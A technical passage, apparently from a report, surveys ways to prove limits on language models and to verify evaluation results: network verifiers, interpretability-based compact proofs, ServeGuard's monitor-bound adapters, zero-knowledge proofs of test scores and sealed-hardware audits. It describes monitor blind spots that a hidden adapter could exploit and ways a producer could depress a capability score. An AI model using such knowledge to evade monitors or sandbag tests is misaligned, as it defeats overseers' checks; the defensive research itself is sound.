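Testing covers only the inputs and methods that testers try. The weights determine a model's response to every input, so a proof that starts from the weights could cover inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers can already prove limits this way for small networks, but for language models they have had to accept either weaker evidence or a narrower claim.

### What network verifiers can prove

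A *neural-network verifier* is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network's output for every input in some region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) gives the form that one leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses:

$$F(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{B}.$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is a box, which gives each input number its own range. $F$ might be the correct label's score minus a wrong label's score, in which case the proof shows that no input in the box gets that wrong label.

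A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works. Its input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

$$y = 1.5 - \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x).$$

The verifier has to prove that $y$ is always positive. Each neuron's output is at most 1, but this shows only that $y \ge -0.5$. The bound is too loose because it treats the two neurons separately, although they can't both reach 1 for the same $x$. One solution is to split the range of $x$ at zero. When $x$ is positive, the second neuron's output is 0, so $y \ge 0.5$. The same bound holds when $x$ is negative.

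α,β-CROWN can also limit each neuron with a sloping line instead of a constant. Between −1 and 1, $\max(0,x)$ is at most $(1+x)/2$ and $\max(0,-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. These add up to 1 whatever $x$ is, which proves $y \ge 0.5$ without a split. In larger networks the lines fit less well, so the verifier keeps splitting the box until the bounds are good enough or time runs out. It can work on tens of thousands of boxes at once.

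*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 verifiers and ranks α,β-CROWN first. The test problems included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Llama-3.1-8B has roughly 60 times as many weights as VGG-16. The narrow range of inputs covered is a greater limitation than network size, since a typical claim about an image classifier covers only slight changes to one picture.

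### Proofs that a recipient can check

If a verifier finds an input that breaks the claim, anyone can check this by running the network on that input. But if it reports that no such input exists, the recipient has to trust the verifier, which is a large program. Such programs occasionally have bugs, as Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*.

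One verifier, Marabou, can export a proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the format, a tree that records every split the verifier made. In the two-neuron example, the tree would have one split and two end points. At each end point, the proof gives a list of multipliers that combine the network's constraints into a contradiction, much like the multipliers that proved the 32-gigabyte memory limit at the start of this report. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that one list can be checked quickly, in time proportional to the size of the constraints and the length of the numbers.

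The proof tree can be enormous. If a proof had to split on each of 30 neurons in every combination, the tree would have $2^{30}$ end points, or about a billion. Marabou also has to turn off some of its faster methods when it records a proof. Elboher and colleagues propose proving the claim for a smaller network, then proving that the smaller network's range of outputs always includes the original's output. They had not yet built or evaluated a complete system.

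Many verifiers prove properties of the network in exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs it rounds each result, so the proof may not match the program's behavior near a limit. Ladner and colleagues dealt with this by checking every counterexample with fixed software versions, though they say no rule can settle the closest cases for all implementations. A certificate should therefore leave a margin larger than the rounding error.

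### Proofs based on an explanation

A proof of how capable a model is has to cover its performance on a whole task, rather than a small region around one input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes a way to get such a proof from an explanation of how the model works.

The researcher first studies the weights to find out how the model does the task, and uses the explanation to write a verifier program $C$. The program reads the weights of a model $M$ and returns a number. A general argument shows that, for any weights in a model of that design, the number is never above the model's true average score on inputs drawn from $D$:

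$$C(M) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,\text{score}(M,x)\,].$$

A recipient who has checked the argument can run $C$ on the weights and rely on the result. If the explanation fits the model badly, $C$ returns a lower number, which is less useful but still correct.

Gross and colleagues tried this on a transformer with one layer and one attention head. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test every one. They trained 151 models from different random starts, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

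The models all solved the task in much the same way. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. Most of the attention therefore goes to the largest number, which the model copies to its output.

One proof shows that if the model is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on an input of four numbers. The simpler inputs contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For the input 5, 9, 40, 12, it is enough to check inputs made from 40, 12 and 5 and those made from 40, 12 and 9. The program then only has to consider combinations of three numbers, which takes about 4 million times fewer operations than trying every input. Faster proofs consider combinations of two and use more of the explanation.

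| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average over 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | $3.4 \times 10^{7}$ | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | $2.1 \times 10^{6}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, adding up worst cases more crudely | $2.1 \times 10^{6}$ | 34.9% |
| Combinations of two, with a crude limit on one minor component | $2.1 \times 10^{6}$ | 0.0003% |

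The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee changes. It drops from 70.2% to 34.9% because the proof adds together worst cases that can't occur at the same time, as the failed first attempt with two neurons did. The component in the last row contributes almost nothing to the model's answers, but a loose limit on it destroys the guarantee.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of $C$. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds and relied on more understanding of the model. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. For reasons like these, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations of neural networks, though Jaburi also contributed to the original proofs.

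### Why the method has not reached language models

The main obstacle is the part of the model that nobody can explain. Four tables of weights determine how strongly the small transformer attends to each number. Their product is a table with a very simple pattern plus a small remainder. But if the proof simplifies each table separately and assumes that the remainders combine in the worst possible way, the calculated error is orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which makes the bound useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across a network's layers.

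Writing a new proof by hand for each model and task is also slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) outlines how to automate it. A *crosscoder* is a second network that learns to describe the activity in many of a model's layers with one shared list of features, such as a feature for key objects in a sentence. The proof would replace the model's activity with this description and limit the error at each layer. Each layer's limit is the previous layer's limit multiplied by the most the layer can amplify an error, plus any new error.

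Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. In a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature strength at an average neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this share to 80% but made its description of the model about 20% less accurate. The method gives a meaningful bound within a single *MLP layer*, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, but the bound for the whole model is still vacuous, meaning it excludes nothing.

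Nobody appears to have proved an upper limit on a harmful ability in this way. Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on accuracy, but their method works for any formally defined score, including the share of tasks a model fails. A proof that Larch-8B fails at least 80% of the time would also prove that it succeeds at most 20% of the time. But the producer would need to formally define a successful attack, fix a distribution of prompts, and explain the model well enough to avoid a vacuous result. Even then, the proof would not cover an attacker who chose unusual prompts or trained the model further, which would change the weights.

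### BlockCert and the limits of sampled prompts

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) issues certificates for parts of real language models by measuring errors on sample prompts instead of proving a limit for all inputs. It copies a *block* (one transformer layer) into a simple, explicit format and records how closely the copy's outputs match the original's.

The certificate lists the model, the block, the prompts, the largest and average errors, and the share of tokens for which the error was small. It also contains hashes of the weights and other files. A program compares the hashes, runs the copy again and checks that the figures match. Processing five blocks of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, took about 30 seconds on a laptop-class computer.

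Andric applied this to GPT-2 small, all 22 blocks of TinyLlama and three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B. The copies closely matched the originals. When Andric replaced every block of TinyLlama with its copy, the model predicted the test text almost exactly as well as before. A close match is to be expected, because the copies use the original weights in the same arrangement and differ only in how the arithmetic is done. The experiment shows that the certificate format works on models of this size, but it doesn't provide a simpler description of them.

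The TinyLlama stress test used ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. Andric wrote them by hand, so the largest error measured on them is weak evidence about the error on other prompts. Even if the ten had been a random sample of users' prompts, up to 26% of other prompts could produce a larger error than any of the ten, at 95% confidence. A limit proved for all inputs would hold for every prompt, including one an attacker designed to break it.

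Andric also proved a theorem in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, about how block errors add up. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the largest error that copy $i$ can make on any input, and $L_j$ the most that block $j$ can amplify an error it receives. For a model $F$ with $n$ blocks and its copy $\hat F$,

$$\|\hat F(x) - F(x)\| \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n} L_j \Big).$$

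The theorem is correct, but it needs values of $\varepsilon_i$ that hold for every input, and Andric has only measured values. The available limits on amplification are also very loose, ranging from about 160,000 to 600,000 for five blocks of TinyLlama. If all 21 blocks after the first had the smallest of these limits, an error of 0.002 in the first block could grow to more than $10^{106}$. The largest error Andric measured anywhere in the reassembled model was about 2. A certificate that cited the Lean proof without saying where the numbers came from would make the result look much stronger than it is.

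### An adapter that carries its own proof

*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) avoids these difficulties by proving a much narrower property, which the producer builds into the weights. Dahlem and Vieira describe it as the model equivalent of proof-carrying code. It applies to adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model. A company selling an adapter for a public model may want to keep some of the adapter's weights secret, while the customer wants to know that it contains nothing hidden.

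Many safety monitors read a model's internal activity, which at each layer is a list of numbers for each token. Such a monitor usually calculates only a few weighted sums of those numbers, so it can't detect changes that leave all the sums the same. A malicious adapter could respond to signals carried by such changes.

Searching a finished adapter for this behaviour doesn't work well, because honest adapters also use directions that the monitor can't detect. The monitor that Dahlem and Vieira studied on GPT-2 missed 640 of the 768 activation dimensions. An ordinary trained adapter had 88% of its weight, measured by size, in those 640 dimensions, and a random one had 91%. Dahlem and Vieira therefore require the adapter to read only what the monitor can detect.

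The adapters they use are the product of two small tables of weights, $B$ and $A$. Table $A$ reads the model's activity $x$, and $B$ turns the result into a change in the layer's output, so the adapter adds $BAx$. If $M$ is the table of weighted sums that the monitor calculates, the requirement is that some table $C$ exists for which

$$A = CM.$$

The adapter's contribution is then $BCMx$, which depends on $x$ only through the monitor's sums $Mx$. For any change $\delta$ that the monitor can't see, $M\delta = 0$, so

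$$BA(x+\delta) = BCMx + BCM\delta = BAx.$$

The change has no effect on the adapter's contribution, whatever $B$ contains.

For example, suppose the activity consists of three numbers and the monitor reads the first two. If $C = (2, 5)$, then

$$A = CM = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero means that the third number doesn't affect the adapter's output. No choice of $C$ could produce $A = (2, 5, 1)$, so an adapter that used the third number would fail the check.

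The producer trains $B$ and $C$ and calculates $A$ by multiplying $C$ by $M$, so the identity holds from the start and the producer doesn't have to search for a proof after training. Similarly, the Camelot programmers wrote programs in a form that the memory analysis could handle. In two instruction-following tests on a model with 500 million weights, adapters that satisfied the identity kept 98–99% of the improvement that unrestricted ones achieved, even when the monitor had access to only a quarter of the dimensions.

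### What the recipient checks

The base model, the monitor $M$ and table $B$ are public. Tables $A$ and $C$ are secret, and the producer publishes a commitment to them. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed tables satisfy $A = CM$. Anyone can calculate $M$ from the base model, so the producer can't substitute a monitor that suits its adapter.

The proof multiplies $A$ and $CM$ by a random list of numbers and checks that the results agree, instead of comparing every entry. If the tables differ anywhere, the probability that they pass one test is at most about 1 in 8,000. The proof uses ten tests, which reduces this to about $2^{-130}$. The random numbers depend on the commitment, so the producer can't choose them first and design the tables to match.

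Dahlem and Vieira report these figures for GPT-2, which has 12 layers:

| What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, identity only | 6.4 s | 96 ms | 5.5 KB |
| One layer, identity and commitment | 48 s | 347 ms | 6.0 KB |
| All 12 layers, identity and commitment | 555 s | 4.1 s | 70 KB |

The proof takes little compute because it covers one small multiplication in each layer and doesn't require running the model. Most of the extra time in the second row comes from tying the identity to the commitment. The producer makes the proof once, and it holds for every input.

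A customer who runs the adapter needs $A$ itself, so the producer gives that customer the secret tables. A program called the guard then confirms that the tables match the commitment and satisfy the identity exactly. This catches a producer or distributor that proves one adapter and delivers another. The guard can't show that the computer then uses the checked tables, because that would require something like attestation.

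Recipients also have to trust the cryptography, the program that calculates $M$ and the identity of the base model. Dahlem and Vieira checked the central algebra in Lean, but not the cryptographic argument. The measured proofs cover only a monitor based on a single attention head and the *value* tables, which determine what information attention passes on. An adapter that changes other parts of the model would need further proofs.

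The certificate shows only that the adapter adds no response to signals the monitor can't detect. The base model may already respond to such signals. In the instruction-following tests, a well-designed monitor that covered a quarter of the dimensions left no such response in the base model, but a randomly chosen one left 89% of it. The adapters performed almost equally well with both monitors. A recipient therefore has to check which monitor the certificate names, because the adapter's performance doesn't indicate the monitor's quality.

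### Structural and behavioural guarantees

The identity $A = CM$, memory use and serial depth are *structural* properties, which describe the weights and the calculations they perform. A *behavioural* property describes what the model does, such as refusing a request or writing a working attack. Proofs can cover behaviour when it is defined exactly in terms of the output, as in the rule that a collision-avoidance network must never advise a turn towards another aircraft. Dangerous capabilities usually lack such a definition.

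Dahlem and Vieira state that ServeGuard does not certify the behaviour of the model in use. They built an adapter that reads only what the monitor can see and passes both the proof and the guard. Its effect on the model's output was seven times as large for one trigger prompt as for ordinary prompts. The signal was visible to the monitor, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that the monitor would flag it.

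Proving safety from the structural property requires another premise, such as that the monitor detects every dangerous signal in its input. At present only tests can support that premise, so the safety claim is no stronger than those tests. The proof still makes testing easier, because testers no longer need to consider what the adapter might read outside the monitor's input.

Such a certificate doesn't limit an adapter's cyber capability, though a customer could easily assume it does. Suppose someone sells an adapter for Larch-8B that raises its success rate at attacking vulnerable programs from 6% to 30%. The adapter could have a valid ServeGuard proof for every layer, since it can learn to write better attacks without reading anything hidden from the monitor. The proof would support a separate claim, whose quantity is "no added response to signals outside monitor $M$", and the cyber limit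 for the combined model would still need its own tests.

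## Proving that a test was run as reported

A certified limit on a dangerous capability usually depends on a test that the certificate's recipient did not witness. A producer who wanted a low score could test a weaker model, add a hidden instruction to answer badly, or invent the numbers. If the weights are public, a recipient with suitable hardware can repeat the test. If they aren't, the producer can supply a cryptographic proof that its model gave the reported answers, or run the test on hardware that signs the result.

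### Proving a score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, set out the cryptographic route. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without contacting the producer. The method has five steps:

1. The producer turns the model into a circuit and publishes a hash of the weights, $H(W)$. This step also creates a proving key, which the producer uses to make proofs, and a verification key, which recipients use to check them.
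2. The producer runs the model on the test items in the ordinary way and stores each input $x$ and output $y$.
3. For each item, it generates a proof that weights with the hash $H(W)$ turn $x$ into $y$. The weights stay secret.
4. It combines the proofs into a single package that supports the score.
5. After release, a user or auditor can pick an answer that the service has given and ask the producer to prove that weights with the same hash produced it.

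The last step is to show that the model in service is the one that was tested. Because proofs are slow to produce, the service can answer immediately and later prove which model it used, or do so only when challenged. Each challenge covers a single answer, but many random challenges can catch even rare substitutions. If a producer secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers.

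The producer can package the proofs in two main ways. A plain bundle shows every output, so recipients can calculate the score themselves and look for problems the producer didn't report, such as a face-recognition system's lower accuracy for some groups. But a competitor could train a copy of the model on those outputs. The producer can instead make a further proof that keeps the outputs secret and reveals only the score. That suits a hacking test, where the outputs may include working attacks, but somebody then has to audit the scoring program.

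South and colleagues tried the method on small models. The proofs for a full test on handwritten digits took up less than 100 megabytes. Testing a small GPT-2-style language model on a sample of programming problems required a separate proof for every token the model generated.

### How a checker avoids repeating the calculation

In early 2025, such proofs were far too slow for large language models. *TopLoc* (2025) estimated that proving a single 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days, or roughly 1,000 seconds per token, and that checking it would take another 18 days. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or about 0.02 seconds per token.

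The two figures come from different models and hardware, so better methods explain only part of the difference. Sable can save significant work by proving one pass over the complete text instead of a separate pass for each token, because the producer already has the whole reply when it starts the proof.

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying lists of numbers and adding up the products. Sable checks this work with a technique called *sumcheck*. Suppose the producer claims that multiplying the lists (1, 3) and (2, 5) entry by entry and adding the products gives 17. Each list can be written as a straight line that passes through its two entries at $x=0$ and $x=1$:

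$$a(x) = 1 + 2x, \qquad b(x) = 2 + 3x.$$

The producer sends the product of the two lines,

$$g(x) = a(x)\,b(x) = 2 + 7x + 6x^2.$$

The checker confirms that $g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 15 = 17$, then picks a random value of $x$, such as 4, and confirms that $g(4) = 126$ matches $a(4) \times b(4) = 9 \times 14$. A producer who claimed the answer was 18 would have to send a different formula. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two values of $x$, and Sable chooses from about $2^{124}$ values, so the false formula would almost certainly fail this check.

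With longer lists, each round of questions halves the lists, so a million entries take 20 rounds. At the end, the checker needs one value calculated from each list, and the producer proves that each value is consistent with its commitments to the weights and the intermediate results. Sable handles functions such as exponentials with published tables, and the producer proves that each pair of input and output appears in the table. In the final version, the random choices come from hashes of the producer's earlier messages, so the checker doesn't have to take part.

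The proof does its arithmetic with remainders after division by a fixed prime, about 2.1 billion. This is fast but could let a wrong result pass. If the prime were 7, then $3 \times 4 = 12$ would leave the remainder 5, and a dishonest producer could pass off 5 as the product. Sable therefore also proves that the numbers in each step are too small for this to happen. Solberg puts the chance that a false proof passes at about $2^{-103}$ per attempt.

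The record of the whole calculation is too large to keep in memory. For a text of 16,384 tokens, it has about 600 billion entries. Sable works through the model layer by layer and recalculates earlier results as needed. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) also divides the proof by layer.

### Ways to lower a score

A recipient who relies on an upper limit needs to know that the producer didn't hold the model back during the test. Sable blocks several ways of holding it back. The proof covers the full text the model received, so a recipient who knows what the prompt should be will notice an added instruction to answer badly. The proof also covers the rule for when the model stops writing. Otherwise, a producer could cut off each reply before the right answer, and the shortened reply would still pass verification.

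When the model chooses tokens at random, the recipient supplies a random number that helps determine the choices, so the producer can't generate ten answers and submit the worst. But the producer could refuse to return a proof when it dislikes the answer. Sable can also fail to produce a proof for a legitimate reason, since some inputs could push a number outside its permitted range. This didn't happen with any input Solberg tried, including about 3.4 million tokens of ordinary test text and 160 texts designed to cause trouble.

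A recipient can count missing proofs against the producer by treating those items as successes. If a model succeeds on 6 of 100 items and the proofs for 3 other items are missing, the upper limit should be calculated from 9 successes.

The weight commitment must come from somewhere other than the producer's server. For an open model, anyone can calculate it from the published files. The recipient must do the same for the lookup tables and other constants, because a producer who could choose the tables could change what the model does.

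### What a thousand test items cost

Solberg calculates that the proof for one 4,096-token item costs 6.4 cents at a public rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. For a hypothetical test of 1,000 such items, the table compares proving them all with rerunning the same integer version of the model.

| | Prove every item | Run every item again |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time | 25.7 hours | 31 minutes |
| GPU cost | $64 | $1.29 |
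| Recipient downloads | 132 GiB of proofs | About 30 GiB of weights |
| Recipient's work | 5.2 hours on one processor core | 31 minutes on a GPU |

The proofs cost 64 dollars, which is little compared with the cost of designing a serious capability test. But if the model is open, a recipient who has a large GPU, or can rent one for half an hour, gains almost nothing from them. The proofs are more than four times the size of the model, and checking them takes longer than repeating the test. Proving four items together reduces the cost to about 44 dollars and the download to 58 GiB, which is still larger than the model.

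The proofs are more useful to a recipient who can't run the model, such as a small regulator with ordinary computers. They can also still be checked if the weights later disappear from the internet. Solberg calls Sable's output an auditor's proof because it is too large to send with every answer.

A recipient can save most of the expense by asking for proofs of only some items. The producer first publishes all 1,000 outputs, and the recipient then picks 50 at random to be proved. To lower a score from 20% to 10%, the producer would have to falsify 100 outputs, and the recipient would catch at least one of them about 99.5% of the time. The 50 proofs would cost about 3 dollars and take up 6.6 GiB. If the producer falsified only 10 outputs, the recipient would catch at least one about 40% of the time, so this method works best when the certified limit leaves some margin above the score.

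Long tests cost much more to prove. At Sable's prices, proving a full 50-million-token attempt at one of AISI's hacking challenges would cost about $800, while running an average attempt costs about $10. Sable also ran out of memory on a single text of 32,768 tokens, the length that Larch-8B's cyber claim allows.

### The proof concerns an integer version

Computers usually run language models with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and $1{,}000 + 8$ rounds to 1,010. GPUs may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they process together, and a tiny difference can change a token and everything the model writes after it.

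A cryptographic proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result. Solberg therefore converts the model to a version that uses only integers and a fixed rule for every rounding step. The proof applies to this integer version. Given the same text, the integer version and the original have the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. An ordinary 8-bit version matches the original at 95.5%.

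The effect on test scores is smaller than these figures suggest.

| Qwen2.5-32B | Original (16-bit) | Ordinary 8-bit version | Sable's integer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.2% | 83.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.0% |

The integer version may write different text and still reach the right answer, but its behaviour can change in other ways. Solberg also tested Qwen3-32B, and its integer version began 527 of 1,319 mathematics answers in a step-by-step style that the original used for 92.

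When the test is meant to limit a dangerous capability, even a small loss of accuracy in the integer version is unsafe, because the original model may do better than the proven score. The producer can avoid this problem by releasing or serving the integer version. Solberg's program for running it was about as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version when handling one request at a time, and 79% as fast when handling 32 together. A producer that keeps serving the original needs separate evidence that the two versions have similar capabilities.

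Even without proofs, a recipient who repeats the test with the integer version can compare the outputs exactly, because that version gives the same result on any computer that follows its rules.

### Hiding the weights

Sable isn't suitable for a model whose weights must stay secret. Each proof reveals a small random sample of the encoded weights, and an outsider could reconstruct them all after about 19,000 proofs, or nineteen tests of 1,000 items each.

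FlashProve, which Anthropic released as a prototype in November 2026, does hide the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. One H100 GPU proved about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes, and checking it took about 21 seconds on a single processor thread.

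At that rate, a test with 1,000 items of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 GPU-hours to prove, and the proofs would total about 19 gigabytes. The producer also has to commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes but covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

FlashProve proves less about each reply than Sable does. According to Solberg, a proof normally checks only one token, the model's top choice to follow a given text. That is enough for a multiple-choice test answered with a single letter, but not for a test in which the model writes attack code. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard than being the model's top choice. FlashProve doesn't check random choices of tokens, and a reply that the producer has cut short passes as complete.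 A recipient could reduce that risk by requiring every reply to contain the model's end token or reach an agreed length.

Like Sable, FlashProve works on an integer version of the model. This version's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. According to Solberg's comparison, Anthropic reported no scores on standard tests for the integer version.

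The trusted base includes the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team wrote one checker in C++ for everyday use and a slower one in Lean, where they also proved that the protocol is sound. The two checkers agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The program that generates the proofs hasn't been formally verified. A bug there couldn't make a correct checker accept a false result, but it might expose the weights.

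An outside tester could use FlashProve to confirm that the model it tested is the one in service, as Enter.co's *FlashProve* points out. A regulator could use it to check that a company serves only approved models. Both uses would require AI companies to publish a commitment for each model they release. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use the system.

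### Checking only part of the calculation

Proving the whole calculation can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights, so Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) prove only a random part of it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, uses sampling to check the floating-point model that a company actually serves.

In Song's design, the provider commits in advance to its weights, number formats and hidden prompts. The model runs normally while a small program records intermediate results. Afterwards, a random draw selects parts of the calculation, and the provider proves that the result of each selected part is within rounding error of the correct one. Each check starts from the recorded inputs to that part, so rounding differences from earlier parts don't accumulate.

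Song's guarantee applies only when the share of wrong calculations or tokens reaches a published threshold. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers trying to save money. A provider that sends a request to a cheaper model gets almost every part of the calculation wrong, so it fails even with a high threshold.

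A producer who wants a low test score can run the full calculation and then change a single token, which is enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one on a multiple-choice test. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6, but the producer could still change a few tokens. FlashProve-Next could therefore help a customer who suspects a cheap substitute, but it gives weak evidence for an upper limit on capability.

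The system is also at an early stage. A proof for a model with 600 million weights took 450 seconds of GPU time, and the argument that the newest version hides the weights is still incomplete.

### Running the test in sealed hardware

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues run the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Their protocol has three steps, and each produces an attestation that links specific items.

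| Step | What happens inside the TEE | What the attestation ties together |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare (optional) | A program compresses the model | The hashes of the original and compressed models |
| Audit | The auditor's code tests the model | The hashes of the model, audit code and test data, and the score |
| Serve | The model answers a user's prompt | The model, prompt, response and audit score |

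Before each step, the TEE starts from a publicly known program and creates a pair of encryption keys. It signs a report containing the program's hash and the public key. The producer checks this report, then encrypts the model so that only that TEE can read it. In the audit, the auditor does the same with the test code and data. This keeps the test questions hidden from the producer and the weights hidden from the auditor.

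The attestations from the first two steps go into a public log. When the producer later loads a model to serve users, the TEE compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. A user who gets a harmful answer can show a regulator the last attestation as evidence that the audited model produced it. The preparation step proves that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two would score similarly.

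Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. Nitro Enclaves run only on CPUs, so the prototype couldn't use a GPU.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with TEE, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor without TEE, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without TEE, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 |

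The paper's summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU. That figure compares the second and third rows, so it leaves out the cost of the TEE. The TEE slows the model by only about 10%, but it needs a larger machine, so the test costs 2.2 times as much as on the same processor without a TEE. The protected test therefore costs about 48 times as much as an ordinary run on a GPU.

A thousand items of 4,096 tokens would take this prototype about 26 days and cost about $240, which is more than Sable's proofs cost for a model four times as large. The comparison is rough because Sable's texts were almost all prompt, which is faster to process than text the model has to generate.

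Most of the expense comes from the ordinary processor. Nvidia's H100 GPU can run as part of a TEE, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished system using such GPUs could cost as little as five times as much as an ordinary run. The same test would then cost about 25 dollars. But in 2025 they reported that this protection didn't extend across several GPUs. A single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for a model with 8 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, but not for one with 70 billion. Song says the method also depends on particular GPUs and doesn't work on other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

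AI companies have other reasons to adopt this hardware. Anthropic has described protecting its model weights and its users' data with servers whose trustworthiness can be verified. A company that already had such servers could use them for audits at less additional expense.

### Depending on the chip's manufacturer

A TEE's signature is only as reliable as the chip and its manufacturer. Researchers have found attacks that infer secrets from side effects of a calculation, such as how long it takes. Others interfere with the processor while it runs, or make it treat two memory addresses as the same location.

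The signed report identifies the firmware and the program, so recipients can reject a version with a known flaw, but not one with a flaw that only the attacker knows. Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could sign any score for any model, and the signature would look valid. Recipients would also have reason to doubt earlier results from the same chip. A cryptographic proof doesn't have this weakness, because its producer holds no secret key that could make a false result pass.

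Schnabl and colleagues argue that memory encryption protects the test even from someone with physical access to the machine. The manufacturers are less optimistic and exclude physical attacks from the protection they claim. Running the audit at a cloud company with no stake in the result, rather than in the producer's building, would reduce the risk of such an attack.

The audit could also run on TEEs from several manufacturers. A recipient would then need to trust only one manufacturer to believe the score. But every machine would hold the weights and test questions, so a flaw in any machine could expose them.

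Sealed hardware has a clear advantage when the model uses tools during a test. In Larch-8B's cyber test, the model compiles code, runs it and reads the error messages. The auditor could put the compiler, the debugger and the vulnerable programs in the TEE with the model, and the attestation would cover all of them. A proof of the model's calculation treats each error message as part of the prompt. It shows that the model's response to the message was calculated correctly, but not that the message came from the compiler. A producer could invent error messages that mislead the model, and the proofs would still pass.

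### Choosing a method

The simplest check is to repeat the test, but small numerical differences can make honest runs of a floating-point model produce different outputs. To allow for this, *TopLoc* stores a fingerprint of the model's internal activity, using 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. A checker who has the model processes the text again and compares fingerprints, allowing for rounding. In the published experiments, this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and flagged no honest runs. The fingerprint for a 4,096-token reply is about 33 kilobytes, compared with 135 MiB for Sable's proof.

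| Method | What the recipient trusts | What others get to see | Cost compared with an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the test | Their own computer | Weights and test items | About the same |
| *TopLoc* | Whoever holds the model and compares the fingerprints | The checker sees weights and test items | Little extra, and checking is faster than the original run |
| Solberg's Sable | Cryptography and the checking program | Test items, outputs and eventually the weights | 41 to 50 times for Qwen2.5-32B |
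| Anthropic's FlashProve | Cryptography and the checking program | Test items and outputs | 72 to 94 times |
| Schnabl and colleagues' prototype | The chip's manufacturer and the program in the TEE | Only the score | 48 times, perhaps 5 with a suitable GPU |

For an open model such as Larch-8B, it is usually better to publish the test items and logs so that others can repeat the test than to supply proofs. Recipients who can't run the model could rely on several independent organisations that have repeated the test.

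For a closed model, sealed hardware is currently the more practical choice, especially if the test is secret or uses tools. Cryptographic proofs suit short tests where the recipient doesn't trust the producer's hardware. The computation they require is falling quickly, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. A producer could also combine the methods by running the full test in sealed hardware and cryptographically proving a random sample of the model's answers.

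### A genuine record of a poor test

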